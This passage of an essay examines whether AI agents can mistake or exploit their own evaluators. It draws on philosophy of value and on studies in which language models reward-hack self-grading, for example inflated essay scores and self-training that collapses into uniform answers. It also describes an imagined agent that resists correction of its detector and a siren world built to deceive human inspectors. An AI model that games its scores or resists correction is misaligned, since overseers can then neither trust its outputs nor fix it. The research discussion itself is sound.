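The essay also includes an imagined argument with Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit. The imaginary Soares objects that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring the curse back. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become smarter in a way that leads it to deceive itself, and will avoid doing so if it can foresee the result. The imaginary Soares answers that the AI then still has an alignment problem to solve, with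 its successors. Turner agrees but thinks the AI has advantages in solving it. A commenter on the essay suggested one advantage, that an AI can make exact copies of itself and so doesn't have to trust a successor with a new design.

### People who argue themselves into things

Dai thought humans were a counterexample. People are reflective, have many values that can check one another, and consider very few of the plans open to them. Yet they fairly often fall for scams and join cults, and some invent destructive ideologies.

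Turner replied that in most of these cases somebody else is doing the optimizing, as when people design scams and propaganda to be believed. Dai agreed that this was true of some cases, but thought many crazy religions, ideologies and philosophies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. These people had to search through ideas to make progress, and even that limited search turned up dangerous ones. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

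Dai then asked what would happen with an AI as capable as a whole society. It would presumably have to search as much as the society does, so it should come across dangerous ideas about as often, and perhaps more often if it thinks about matters far from anything in its training.

In the numerical example, if a million people each consider 100 plans, about 1,000 of them will choose an exploit. An AI that made a million such choices would also choose about 1,000 exploits. It would still get 2.46 per choice on average, with the exploits included, so Turner has little to worry about if each exploit can do only limited harm. But the average is misleading if one exploit can disable the AI or permanently change what it values, because the AI has a 63% chance of choosing at least one exploit in its first 1,000 choices. A society of a million also has about 999,000 members who didn't choose an exploit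 and can argue with those who did, whereas an AI may have nobody to correct it.

They also disagreed about whether an AI that limits its search would lose to one that doesn't. Dai expected that, given equal resources, an AI that comes as close as it can to argmax would beat one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an argmax agent has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Turner is right in the numerical example, since searching a million plans takes more computation and ends in disaster. But this assumes that the cautious agent knows where to stop. If exploits are much rarer than it believes, it will stop too early and lose to a rival that searches more.

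Dai's examples show that being reflective and considering few plans isn't enough. The agent also has to judge well which lines of thought to pursue, and people often don't. The examples don't refute the mechanism, because nobody in the debate claimed that it always works.

### When the exploit fools the check as well

Suppose the agent in the table believes that one plan in ten million is an exploit, when exploits are really a hundred times more common. Of the six searches, it will choose the one with 100,000 plans, expecting 3.84 but getting −30. Although the agent has considered its own fallibility and calculated correctly, it does far worse than if it had picked the best of ten plans. Smith and Winkler's corrected scores have the same weakness.

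An exploit can also distort the judgment that is supposed to catch it. Armstrong imagined an evil AI that designs possible futures for people to inspect, including one he called a siren world. At first this world looks complicated and wrong, but something about it makes the inspector want to look deeper. The inspector then seems to learn what goodness is, including things he had only half understood, and each doubt turns into further confirmation that the world is good. But the world contains suffering, hidden in parts too complex for any human to examine. Armstrong noted that the evil AI isn't essential, because a wide enough search through possible futures would find such worlds without one.

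Adding more checks may not help. If a future has to pass a check of its summary, then an automated test, then a human inspection, the search will favor futures that pass all three, whatever else is true of them. Hebbar's mechanism avoids this only because the agent decides whether the search is a good idea before running it. If the agent looks at the selected future first, that future can influence the decision.

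The judgments an agent needs to correct its evaluator may also be ones that nobody can test. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai recalls interning in a software company's cryptography department when someone elsewhere in the company had invented a random number generator and was sure it was secure. Dai had no experience attacking such generators, but he quickly found a way to break it, and the inventor gave up. Experiences like this teach cryptographers to distrust their own confidence. Philosophers rarely learn this lesson, because a critic can usually show only that an idea has a surprising consequence, which a determined believer can accept.

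If Dai is right, people know much less about how often their reasoning about values goes wrong than about how often their codes get broken. An agent in that position would have to guess the exploit rate its whole calculation depends on. Dai's advice is to keep inventing philosophical ideas but not to build anything of great consequence on them. A commenter added that some ideas may be attractive because they exploit weaknesses in human thinking, in which case feeling certain about them would not be evidence for them.

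Some arguments could change an agent's values drastically. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, for example, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true, so we should doubt them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose using these arguments to test AI systems. They reason that if such arguments make a system misaligned, it is probably vulnerable to other failures too. The test is useful because these are serious arguments that philosophers still dispute. An agent can't protect itself by refusing to think about anything that might change its values, because it would then fail to learn of real mistakes.

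### Corrections that can't be undone

An agent that corrects its evaluator uses the corrected version to judge the next correction. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong argues that this makes some errors permanent. Suppose someone wants a fully consistent morality and keeps revising their views until they no longer feel any need to change them. They can judge whether to stop only by the morality they have at that point, so we can be sure only that this morality meets its own standards.

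Armstrong gives the example of a person who wants to preserve human cultures and also wants individuals to be free. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping one makes everything much easier. Once the person has dropped it, the revised morality gives them no reason to restore it. Mistakes are therefore more likely to end the process of revision too early than to prolong it. If each revision has a 1% chance of permanently removing a particular value, that value has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions.

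A commenter on Turner's essay described a similar danger. A kind person might have separate tendencies not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend. If they try to combine these into a single principle, they might become a utilitarian and do terrible things for the greater good. Another commenter thought that this rarely happens, even among people who like philosophy, because their existing values steer them away from it. Someone who values time with their family won't first spend several years working out an exact theory of what makes family time good. This is reassuring as long as the existing values still have influence, but Armstrong worries that they could lose it.

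Armstrong lists several possible remedies, including making fewer errors along the way and staying close to the starting point. One reader proposed a rule that resolving a conflict must never make a morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had once suggested something similar. Another reader objected that some simplifications are improvements. For example, a person who has one set of moral rules for their own race and another for everyone else should replace them with a single set, but the rule would block this change along with harmful simplifications. An agent could also keep old versions of its evaluator and use them to check later changes, though they might reject good changes as well as bad ones.

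### Who checks the checker

An agent that doesn't trust its evaluator could add a second one to check the first, but then nothing checks the second. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, discusses this problem for learning systems in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. Some of a system's hypotheses about the world may be malign, meaning that they contain something with aims of its own. A second level of hypotheses can learn from people's feedback to predict which of the first are malign. But hypotheses at the second level may be malign too, and people have no way to give feedback on those. Adding a third level to check the second would leave the third unchecked.

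In the earlier essay *Learning Normativity*, Demski looks for a way to learn without any final authority, using language as the model. Native speakers make mistakes, so correct English isn't just whatever people write. Nobody has a complete set of rules for it, and even good judges sometimes misjudge a sentence. Although none of these sources defines correct usage, each gives a child a lot of evidence about it, and nearly every child learns it.

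For a machine to learn this way, its teachers must be able to give uncertain feedback. They might tell it that a picture is 90% likely to show a cat, or say only how strongly they lean toward "cat" and let the machine combine this with other evidence. Demski also wants the machine to reinterpret feedback later, for example if it learns that a teacher's judgments are less reliable just before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean unusual and sometimes bad.

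Feedback should also apply to how the machine thinks, including how it handles feedback. This is hard even in theory. Suppose four hypotheses each have a probability of 25%, two of them come from the same suspicious family, and a teacher rules out one of those two. We would like the other to become less probable too, but under the ordinary rules of probability it rises to 33%, as do the two hypotheses outside the family.

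Demski's attempted solution uses quantilizers, which pick at random from, say, the top 1% of a set of mostly safe options instead of taking the option with the highest score. In the numerical example, that would give the agent about 2.61 on average, however many plans there were. A quantilizer needs a way of scoring options, a source of fairly safe options and a setting for how selective to be. Demski has other quantilizers choose all three, and further quantilizers choose the inputs to those, repeating this until another round makes no difference. Teachers can then correct the answers, the scoring, the method of choosing a scoring method, and so on.

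The essay describes two problems with this approach. First, the system's way of responding to feedback stays fixed, so it can't really reinterpret what people tell it. Second, there is still a top level, the collection of options the process starts from. If most of these are malign, they can choose successors that look harmless but have subtle flaws, and then drop out, so teachers who examine the final result won't find them. Teachers could rule out malign options at the start one at a time, but the system wouldn't learn anything general from this, because no higher level had selected those options. The only solution Demski could see was to start with a collection that the process would leave unchanged, and there was no known way to find one without running code that might be malign.

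So an agent can correct its evaluator despite the regress, but only if the agent starts out in fairly good condition. Children learn a language from imperfect speakers because most of what they hear is right and the mistakes differ from speaker to speaker. Likewise, levels of checking help an agent only to the extent that their errors differ.

### Exploit or discovery?

Even an agent that reflects well may not be able to tell whether a surprising plan exploits its evaluator or reveals something about what it values. Shah illustrated this difficulty with the example of the AI that could save energy by making impure diamonds and has to decide whether they count as diamonds. He pointed out that one could say the AI, in seeking efficiency, searches for errors in its concept of a diamond while also trying to defend that concept. He asked how that differed from a grader-optimizer's search for errors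 in its evaluator.

Foster answered that the AI's wish for diamonds would also guide how it thought about the concept of a diamond. It might look for ways to save energy that avoided the question. It might worry that one small concession would lead to others, until the universe was full of things that it doesn't now consider diamonds. If it accepted stones 0.1% less pure each time, after about 700 concessions it would be making stones that were half something else. Foster imagined the AI deciding that 99.9% purity was acceptable, but only after it had found a way to bind itself never to lower the limit again.

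This would prevent a gradual slide, and it shows that the AI isn't trying to fool itself. But it doesn't tell the AI where the limit should be, and it prevents the AI from ever finding out if 99.9% was too strict.

In a discussion a few months later, a reader imagined "liemonds", which are much easier to make than diamonds but which an agent's evaluator can't tell apart from them. The reader expected any good planner to discover them. Another participant replied that an agent that wants diamonds will read about geology and ask jewelers for diamonds, so it will mostly learn about real diamonds, sharpen its idea of them, and have no particular reason to come across liemonds. This may well be true of diamonds, because there are facts about what the word refers to and people who know those facts. The reply is less helpful if the agent values something that has no experts and no agreed examples.

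The reader who invented liemonds also imagined a person who cares about saving lives. This person thinks that people would still be alive if we copied their minds into a pleasant computer simulation where they could do things together, so a good way to save lives is to freeze people's heads now and copy their minds later. This person learned to value saving lives entirely from experiences that involved people with bodies and genes. The plan looks like a bizarre exploit if we judge it by what evolution shaped the concern to do, but the person may see it as the best idea they have ever had.

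On reflection, the person could discover that they were wrong about the facts, for instance if the freezing destroyed the information needed to copy a mind. They might also find a conflict with something else they care about, such as keeping a particular body alive. But suppose the technology works and the person, after long thought, still counts the copies as lives saved. A friend who thinks just as carefully and knows the same facts might conclude that everyone in the simulation was dead, and that a quirk in the concept of a life had misled the person. Each can explain the other's view as the result of a flawed evaluator, but can check that explanation only with their own evaluator.

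## Whether an agent's most basic values can be mistaken

Suppose the two friends who disagree about whether copied minds count as lives saved keep thinking for the rest of their lives, correct their evaluations wherever they see reason to, and still disagree. A fundamental error is a mistaken value judgment that someone would never give up, whatever changes they came to regard as improvements. If one of the friends is making such an error, that friend will never discover it by reflection, and it is unclear what it would mean to call the judgment mistaken.

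### Seeming right and being right

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a version of this difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by imagining someone who keeps a diary of a sensation that has no connection to anything other people can observe. The diarist attends to the sensation, writes "S", and writes "S" again whenever it seems to return. Wittgenstein objected that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and concluded that it makes no sense to call the diarist's use of "S" correct.

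The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that the diarist has nothing to remember, well or badly, so the problem isn't poor memory. A memory, reliable or not, has to be of something definite that existed before anyone remembered it, and nothing the diarist did settled which later sensations would count as S. Consulting the memory again doesn't help. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that its contents are true.

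An agent does much the same when it tests a score by running the same evaluator again. If the evaluator's verdict also determines what "good" means for the agent, a high score is more like a definition than a claim, so it can be neither accurate nor false. If Wittgenstein's point applies, the diamond agent prefers glass beads without being right or wrong about them. Someone who accepts premise 1 might instead want to say that the agent is right to prefer them, since its evaluator's verdict is final.

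The missing standard doesn't have to come from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument is compatible with a person isolated from birth inventing words for the things around him, because those things don't depend on his impressions of them. So a solitary agent could also be mistaken about its values, provided that something other than its current judgment determines what they are.

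On Turner's account of values, that something would have to be the agent's dispositions. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that dispositions aren't enough. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic says that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. The suggestion is absurd, but her past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition.

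The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out two objections Kripke made to the obvious reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to add, so the skeptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those. Second, dispositions describe what she will say, not what she ought to say. If she tends to forget to carry a digit in long sums, she is disposed to give wrong answers, and those answers would count as correct if her meaning were determined by everything she is disposed to say.

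The diamond agent's detector raises the same problem. All its scores in training are equally consistent with an agent that values only diamonds and one that values both diamonds and coated beads. Its disposition to give each bead three points doesn't help us choose between them, because it could be a mistake in applying a value for diamonds or the correct application of a value that covers both.

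Kripke's argument leaves open whether something could settle the matter, and philosophers have proposed many answers. In the answer Kripke found in Wittgenstein, a woman means addition by "plus" if her community considers her to have passed its tests for using the word. The diamond agent's designers could test it in a similar way, and it would fail because of the beads. But the standard would then be the designers', and the agent might not care about it.

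### Moral doubt without moral facts

Moral philosophers face the same question if they deny that moral judgments describe facts. Expressivists hold that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is expressing disapproval of stealing, or some similar attitude that moves people to act. On this view, moral judgments are more like desires than like ordinary beliefs. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) explains why this makes error puzzling. If the cat isn't on the mat, someone who believes it is there has made a mistake, but someone who wants it to be there is only unsatisfied.

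Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer accepted that moral statements can't be true or false. Since the 1980s, Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists can keep ordinary moral talk, a project he calls quasi-realism. On his view, someone who says it is true that stealing is wrong expresses the same disapproval as someone who just says that stealing is wrong. Someone who says that torture would be wrong even if everybody liked it expresses a disapproval of torture that extends to a world where everybody likes it.

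This doesn't yet explain doubt. Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that a person who thinks eating meat is wrong can now add that this is a fact, but still has no way to make sense of the thought that they might be mistaken.

Blackburn's explanation, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), starts from traits he admires, including information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these traits to some degree, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he thinks he might be wrong about meat, he is thinking that an improvement in his outlook might lead him to drop his present view. On this account, moral doubt is part of how people use some of their attitudes to inspect and correct others.

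Bex-Priestley pictures the process as a hall containing every possible observer, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Suppose a man who thinks it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003 most admires an observer called Irene. Irene may see room for improvement in herself and admire Jon, who admires Karen, and so on, until the chain reaches Edna, who wouldn't change anything about herself. When the man wonders whether he is wrong about Iraq, he is wondering whether Edna would disagree with him. If the chain instead goes on forever or leads back to Irene, what matters is whether the observers eventually agree. But different people's chains may not all lead to Edna.

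### The charge of smugness

An imaginary Caligula wants only to make others suffer as much as possible. His outlook is perfectly coherent, and no change he would endorse would lead him to think torture is wrong. Most of us would still say he is mistaken. Egan (2007) argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that quasi-realists can say Caligula is mistaken in this way but can't say that they might be too.

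Call a moral judgment stable if it would survive every change that the person who holds it would endorse as an improvement. The argument then goes as follows:

E1. Another person's moral judgment can be both stable and mistaken, as Caligula's is.

E2. For a quasi-realist, thinking that my own judgment might be mistaken means thinking that some improvement might lead me to give it up.

E3. If my judgment is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.

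E4. So if quasi-realism is true, I can know, without examining any of my judgments, that none of them is both stable and mistaken.

E5. But there is no kind of moral error that other people can make and that I can know in advance I'm not making.

E1, E4 and E5 can't all be true, so a quasi-realist has to give up something that Egan considers part of ordinary moral thought. The conflict arises because she judges everyone by her own standards. She measures Caligula's judgment against improvements that she endorses and he doesn't. But the improvements that would show her own judgment to be mistaken are the same ones that it has to survive to be stable, so her stable judgments can't be mistaken. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, adds that everyone else who accepts quasi-realism will conclude that they have this guarantee too.

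### Improvements that nobody would recognize

In 2009 Blackburn replied that the argument confuses actual improvements with changes that a person would regard as improvements. A man might be so dogmatic that he thinks listening to critics is a weakness. His judgments may survive every change he would welcome, although listening to critics would improve them. They are stable, yet E3 is false of him. Blackburn can accept that any of us might be like this man.

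Ridge accepts the distinction but, like the philosopher Sebastian Köhler, thinks it leaves the main question open. Quasi-realists set out to explain moral thoughts in terms of attitudes and ordinary beliefs, so they have to say what state of mind someone is in when they think "my judgment is stable, but it might be mistaken". Köhler argued in 2015 that this person would have to approve of some course of improvement, believe that it might overturn the judgment, and also believe that no change they regard as an improvement will overturn it. Since the changes they approve of are the ones they regard as improvements, the thought would be inconsistent.

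The example of the dogmatic man doesn't help settle whether an agent's basic values can be mistaken, because we are criticizing him from outside his own values. Someone who worries about being like him already thinks being open-minded would be an improvement, and so has a reason to change that the dogmatic man lacks.

Ridge distinguishes between approving of a series of changes in advance, approving of it in retrospect, and approving of each change as it happens. He thinks stability concerns the last of these, because someone whose judgment would survive every series of changes they approved of step by step has no rational way to abandon it. Blackburn has found a real error in the argument, but he hasn't explained how people could think their own most basic values might be mistaken.

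### What would happen and what could

Ridge tries to supply the missing explanation. He believes that his pen would fall to the floor if he dropped it, but he can't completely rule out a fairy holding it up, so he also accepts that it might stay in the air. These beliefs are consistent because "would" concerns situations much like the actual one, while "might" covers everything he hasn't entirely ruled out. Similarly, he can believe that no improvement would make him stop thinking that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake. He can consistently add that he might be mistaken, because he may have failed to imagine the evidence or argument that could change his mind.

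A critic could ask about a judgment that someone is certain no possible improvement could overturn. Ridge grants that a quasi-realist couldn't doubt such a judgment, but thinks nobody should be that certain, because intelligent philosophers have argued that nothing is good and it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight. The person's certainty would be at fault, whatever their theory of morality. His reply assumes that expressivists can explain degrees of confidence in moral claims, which he acknowledges is itself a hard problem.

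The reply also doesn't address the case Egan had in mind. Gamester points out that it makes sense to say that the pen would fall but could fail to fall, whereas it makes no sense to say that it could both fall and not fall. Ridge has shown how people can believe that their judgment is stable and still doubt whether it is, but not how they can make sense of its being both stable and mistaken. Bex-Priestley concludes that a quasi-realist has to accept that, necessarily, if her judgment is stable, it is true.

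This limits how much doubt a quasi-realist can have. Suppose she is 95% sure that one of her judgments is stable. Her doubt about the judgment can then be at most 5%. A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, could be equally sure that the judgment is stable and also think that one stable judgment in ten is wrong. That adds 9.5 percentage points of doubt, and becoming more certain that the judgment is stable wouldn't remove it.

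### Humility toward other people

In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) thinks smugness is mainly a vice in how people treat each other when they disagree. People who live together have to discuss moral questions, and they can do it badly by being too sure of themselves or by having too little confidence in their convictions. Whatever a quasi-realist believes about stable judgments, she can avoid smugness by not expecting others to be more open to persuasion than she is.

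He also doubts that many human disagreements are fundamental. People who argue about morality usually agree about a great deal, and they are never fully informed or fully rational, so it is hard to know that they would still disagree if they were. As a clear case of fundamental disagreement, he imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and perhaps horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong, and says they are "just very different". We might find their behavior horrible in the way we find cancer or earthquakes horrible.

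This is good advice about how to conduct an argument, but the objection was about error. Two people can listen to each other with equal patience even if neither can make sense of being irreparably wrong. The Others might also leave their galaxy, and Gamester asks what we should say if they came to Earth and we had to share a moral community with them. The designers of the diamond agent would be in roughly that position, since they and the agent disagree about what to do with the same warehouses.

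### Accepting the asymmetry

Bex-Priestley thinks that Egan is right about what quasi-realists have to believe, and that they should accept it. Quasi-realists could instead deny E1, by holding either that everyone's inquiries would lead to the same conclusions or that Caligula's judgments are true for him. But Bex-Priestley thinks that someone like Caligula is possible and is unwilling to say that he speaks the truth, so he gives up E5.

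The position is less arrogant than it sounds, because Bex-Priestley thinks that any of his moral judgments might be wrong, including the most basic, and that many people are better at moral inquiry than he is. But he can't coherently think that he holds a false judgment that no improvement could correct. He has never met anyone he believes to be beyond correction either, though with other people he has to learn this from experience. He counts this limit on self-doubt as an advantage, because people who can't coherently think of themselves as hopeless inquirers don't have to answer a skeptic who suggests that they are.

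Ordinary moral confidence gives this view some support. Lenman says he rarely wonders whether wanton cruelty might be acceptable. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*, argues that people refuse to doubt some moral claims even when they believe many others disagree, and that quasi-realism, unlike realism, can explain why this is often rational.

But if Caligula became a quasi-realist, he would conclude by the same reasoning that he can't be beyond correction. Bex-Priestley says that his own access to moral truth comes from features that make him a fairly good inquirer, and that Caligula lacks them. That is a good reason by Bex-Priestley's standards, but Caligula has different standards. The guarantee follows from how people have to think about their own judgments, and is not evidence that those judgments are true.

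Gamester accepts part of the asymmetry. If someone is less informed and less coherent than I am, I have grounds to think they are more likely to be stuck in an error. But if I consider their outlook no worse than mine, favoring mine would be arbitrary. Gamester proposes that when two such outlooks would still conflict after every improvement, neither judgment is determinately correct. Moral questions can also lack a definite answer in simpler ways. Tapping someone's shoulder to get their attention is permissible and punching it is not, but for some amounts of force in between, there is no definite answer.

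If this is right, and the friends who disagree about copied minds each consider the other's outlook as good as their own, there may be no definite answer to whether the copies count as lives saved. Neither friend would be clearly right or fundamentally mistaken. The same doesn't follow for Caligula, because each person judges which outlooks are reasonable by the standards they would hold after improvement.

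### A standard outside the agent

Moral realists can hold that even an agent's most basic values may be mistaken. If moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, a judgment can still be false after every improvement its holder would endorse, just as a consistent and carefully considered theory of the stars can be false. This is equally true of everyone, so there is no asymmetry to explain, and one of the friends may be wrong about the copies.

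The same independence makes the error hard to detect. Gamester observes that nothing obviously guarantees that people's judgments will match such facts, even if they inquire as well as they can. No remaining argument or experience would persuade someone making a fundamental error to give it up. A realist can say that Caligula's moral faculties are plainly faulty, but Bex-Priestley asks how the realist knows that the fault isn't in their own. Lenman complains that realists credit people with an intuition that detects moral facts but say almost nothing about how it works.

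Evolutionary debunking arguments sharpen this difficulty. The philosopher Sharon Street considers it scientifically indefensible to suppose that evolution led people toward independent moral facts. She argues that quasi-realists who succeed in talking like realists face the same problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that quasi-realists need only a modest kind of objectivity. They can have standards for when to trust a moral judgment without treating it as a measurement of an independent fact. In *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022) describe a continuing debate over whether quasi-realists have to explain why our moral beliefs are generally true, and whether they can.

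An agent may also have no motive to correct the error. Suppose an oracle with a perfect record told Caligula that torture is wrong. If he wanted to do whatever is right, he would have a reason to stop, and his judgment wouldn't have been stable after all. If he cared only about causing suffering, he could believe the oracle and carry on. His actions would still be morally wrong, but he would recognize no reason to stop.

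### From moral judgments to plans

These philosophers are writing about moral judgment, and a planning agent needn't make any moral judgments. Anyone who thinks torture is wrong disagrees with Caligula, but the diamond agent can prefer beads without holding that anyone else ought to. It can therefore know that its designers want diamonds without thinking them mistaken, so the charge of smugness doesn't apply to it. The charge is a problem for quasi-realists because they promised to preserve ordinary moral thought, which the diamond agent doesn't have.

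Moral realism does not refute the four-step argument either, because the second premise defines a planning error as a choice that is bad by the agent's own values. If filling the world with beads is wrong as a matter of independent moral fact, the agent has done something wrong, but it has failed by its own values only if it cares about such facts. If it does, its evaluator is estimating what is right, and premise 1 is false. Otherwise, moral facts are one more outside standard for criticizing the agent, like its designers' wishes.

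The distinction between a present judgment and a stable one does carry over. An agent with no standard beyond its own evaluations can still doubt whether its verdict on a particular plan would last. Value-child may rate a plan above everything else because of a quirk, then reject it after a minute's thought. If his values include the corrections he would accept, the plan was an error by his own standards even though it scored highest. Step 3 is safe only for verdicts that would survive such corrections. An agent that can reflect therefore has reason to wait before acting on a surprising score, especially if it couldn't undo the plan.

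An agent can't coherently think a verdict is wrong by its own standards if the verdict would survive every correction the agent would ever accept. Such stability counts for little on its own, because a judgment can be stable for poor reasons. In Blackburn's account, people can doubt themselves because they admire traits they may not fully have. The diamond agent admires no such traits and would accept no correction to its detector, so its preference for beads is stable by default. The person who wants to copy minds has considered every objection they could find, which gives the friend who disagrees some reason to listen. The diamond agent's designers have no such reason to defer to it about beads.

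## What trained AI models show

We invented the diamond agent, so we know it values nothing beyond its detector's score. With a real AI model, we have to find out whether it treats the score as the final standard or as an estimate of something else it values. Seeing the model choose the highest-scoring option doesn't help much, since an agent may do that in either case. The difference should show in how it responds to an exploit.

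### Three signs

Three behaviors would suggest that a model treats a score as an estimate of something else: disowning an exploit when shown one, accepting a lower score to avoid using it, and repairing the evaluator when possible.

A jeweler who learned that her eye overrates coated beads would admit that the beads had fooled her, turn down a tray of them even though they still looked better to her, and learn to test for coatings. The diamond agent would defend its preference for beads and resist anyone who tried to adjust its detector. A grader-optimizer that cares about future scores might want to adjust the detector, but only to make it more generous. So it matters whether a change makes the evaluator more accurate or just easier to satisfy.

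A model's statements about exploits are the weakest of the three signs, because it can learn that people approve when it disowns them. Giving up score is better evidence because the model loses something by doing so, but it might accept a lower score now for the sake of a later goal.

### A model that grades its own essays

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can grade their own work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studies reward hacking, the usual name in AI research for exploiting a scoring system, by having one model play both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 using a written rubric and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. The researchers started with 23 essays written by people and ran four versions of the procedure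 with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people graded each essay by the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one essay from the same series.

GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were similar to the human scores. As the rewriting went on, it scored the essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

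The researchers also showed each essay to a copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, this copy's scores stayed close to the human graders' scores, while the scores given by the judge inside the conversation diverged from both. The gap between the judge and the human graders appeared when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. It was no longer statistically significant when one could see a single round and the other could see three. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

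The copy worked much like the second set of estimates in Q-learning. But nobody was rewriting essays to raise the copy's scores, so it might not have stayed accurate if it had been the judge.

The overrated essays are exploits by the rubric's standard. It is less clear whether they are exploits by the model's own standard, because the model gave the same essay two different scores, and we don't know which one reflects that standard. If the score it gave outside the conversation is its considered judgment, the model was wrong by its own standard. Researchers could test this by showing it both scores and asking which it stands by, or by letting it choose which judge to use for the next essay. Pan and colleagues measured how far the scores drifted, which doesn't test any of the three signs.

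### Training on agreement with itself

The essay experiment left the model unchanged. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using its own answers as the grading standard. The model attempted each math problem 32 times, and the training program treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that reached it. This method needs no answer key, and it can work because a model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt.

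At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the accuracy of a model trained with the true answers. But on that set its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward it earned for agreeing with itself rose sharply. By then it was writing seemingly random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

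Training could end up there because the reward depends on agreement among the model's attempts. If 20 of the 32 attempts at a problem agree, the average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63. A model that answers "1" to every problem gets a reward of 1 because its attempts always agree. The same model would earn almost nothing if it were graded against an answer key.

The collapse resembles what happened to the chess agent that could replace its own scorer. Each round of training changed the model, whose answers then set the standard for the next round, so the scorer changed along with the model. As one remedy, the researchers recorded the original model's most common answers and used them as the standard throughout training. Training stayed stable, and the model did about as well as before the collapse. In the notation used for the chess agent, this replaces *U*ₚ with *U*. Where the original model's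 most common answer was wrong, training still rewards the mistake.

Another remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers (1% of the training set was enough). Training only on the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse, even after three passes through them. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on a test of just 30 problems, its attempts at each problem nearly always came to agree on one answer, but its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that the model stopped changing once its attempts agreed because there was no more reward to gain.

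In each case the researchers repaired the evaluator or limited its use. The model had no opportunity to do either. It didn't count the votes itself and may not have known that agreement mattered, so the experiment can't show whether it treated agreement as the final standard. It does show that a score built from a model's own judgments can stop tracking what those judgments were about. The final model failed when judged against the correct answers, and also when judged against the answers the original model would usually have given.

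### A score with no stated purpose

The essay scores were supposed to measure quality, and the votes were supposed to indicate the right answer. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used a score that wasn't meant to measure either. He trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 2,400 questions, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, he asked the model, without giving it any criteria, what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give itself, or would give its answer. He then used that number as the reward.

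Zhong did this 60 times, always with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, but the results were very different. Some versions claimed humanlike feelings, and others professed bliss or love for the universe or wrote strings of hyphenated words. One described its answer as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", which Zhong calls reward hacking.

It is hard to say by what standard this is an exploit, because there was no rubric or answer key. If the model's own score is the only standard, self-praise that gets a 9 is as good as a thoughtful answer that gets a 9. Calling the self-praise hacking relies on our idea of a good answer, or perhaps on the untrained model's. But the untrained model graded generously. When asked to grade its own answers, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were 9. Grading that generous hardly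 distinguishes one answer from another, which may be why the runs could diverge so much by chance.

Premise 1 is hard to apply to such a model, because one starting evaluator led to 60 different results and it seems strange to say that the starting model valued all of them. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a model this small may not have anything we should call values. But the result suggests that some models' ratings of themselves are too unstable to count as values. Self-grading is also exploitable in more controlled settings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, one involving self-evaluation, and reports that models often learned to exploit them.

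### An exploit that earns less

An agent can also exploit its reward and end up with less of it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents with built-in needs, somewhat like hunger, that were rewarded for keeping those needs satisfied. When the researchers added an easy action that reset the needs, the agents learned to use it and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned them the most of that same reward.

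The researchers had designed that reward by hand, so they next had a program search for a better one. It adjusted twelve settings of the agents' drives and kept those that worked best. The shortcut wasn't available during the search. When the researchers retrained agents with the chosen settings and made the reset free, those agents did worse than agents with no built-in drives.

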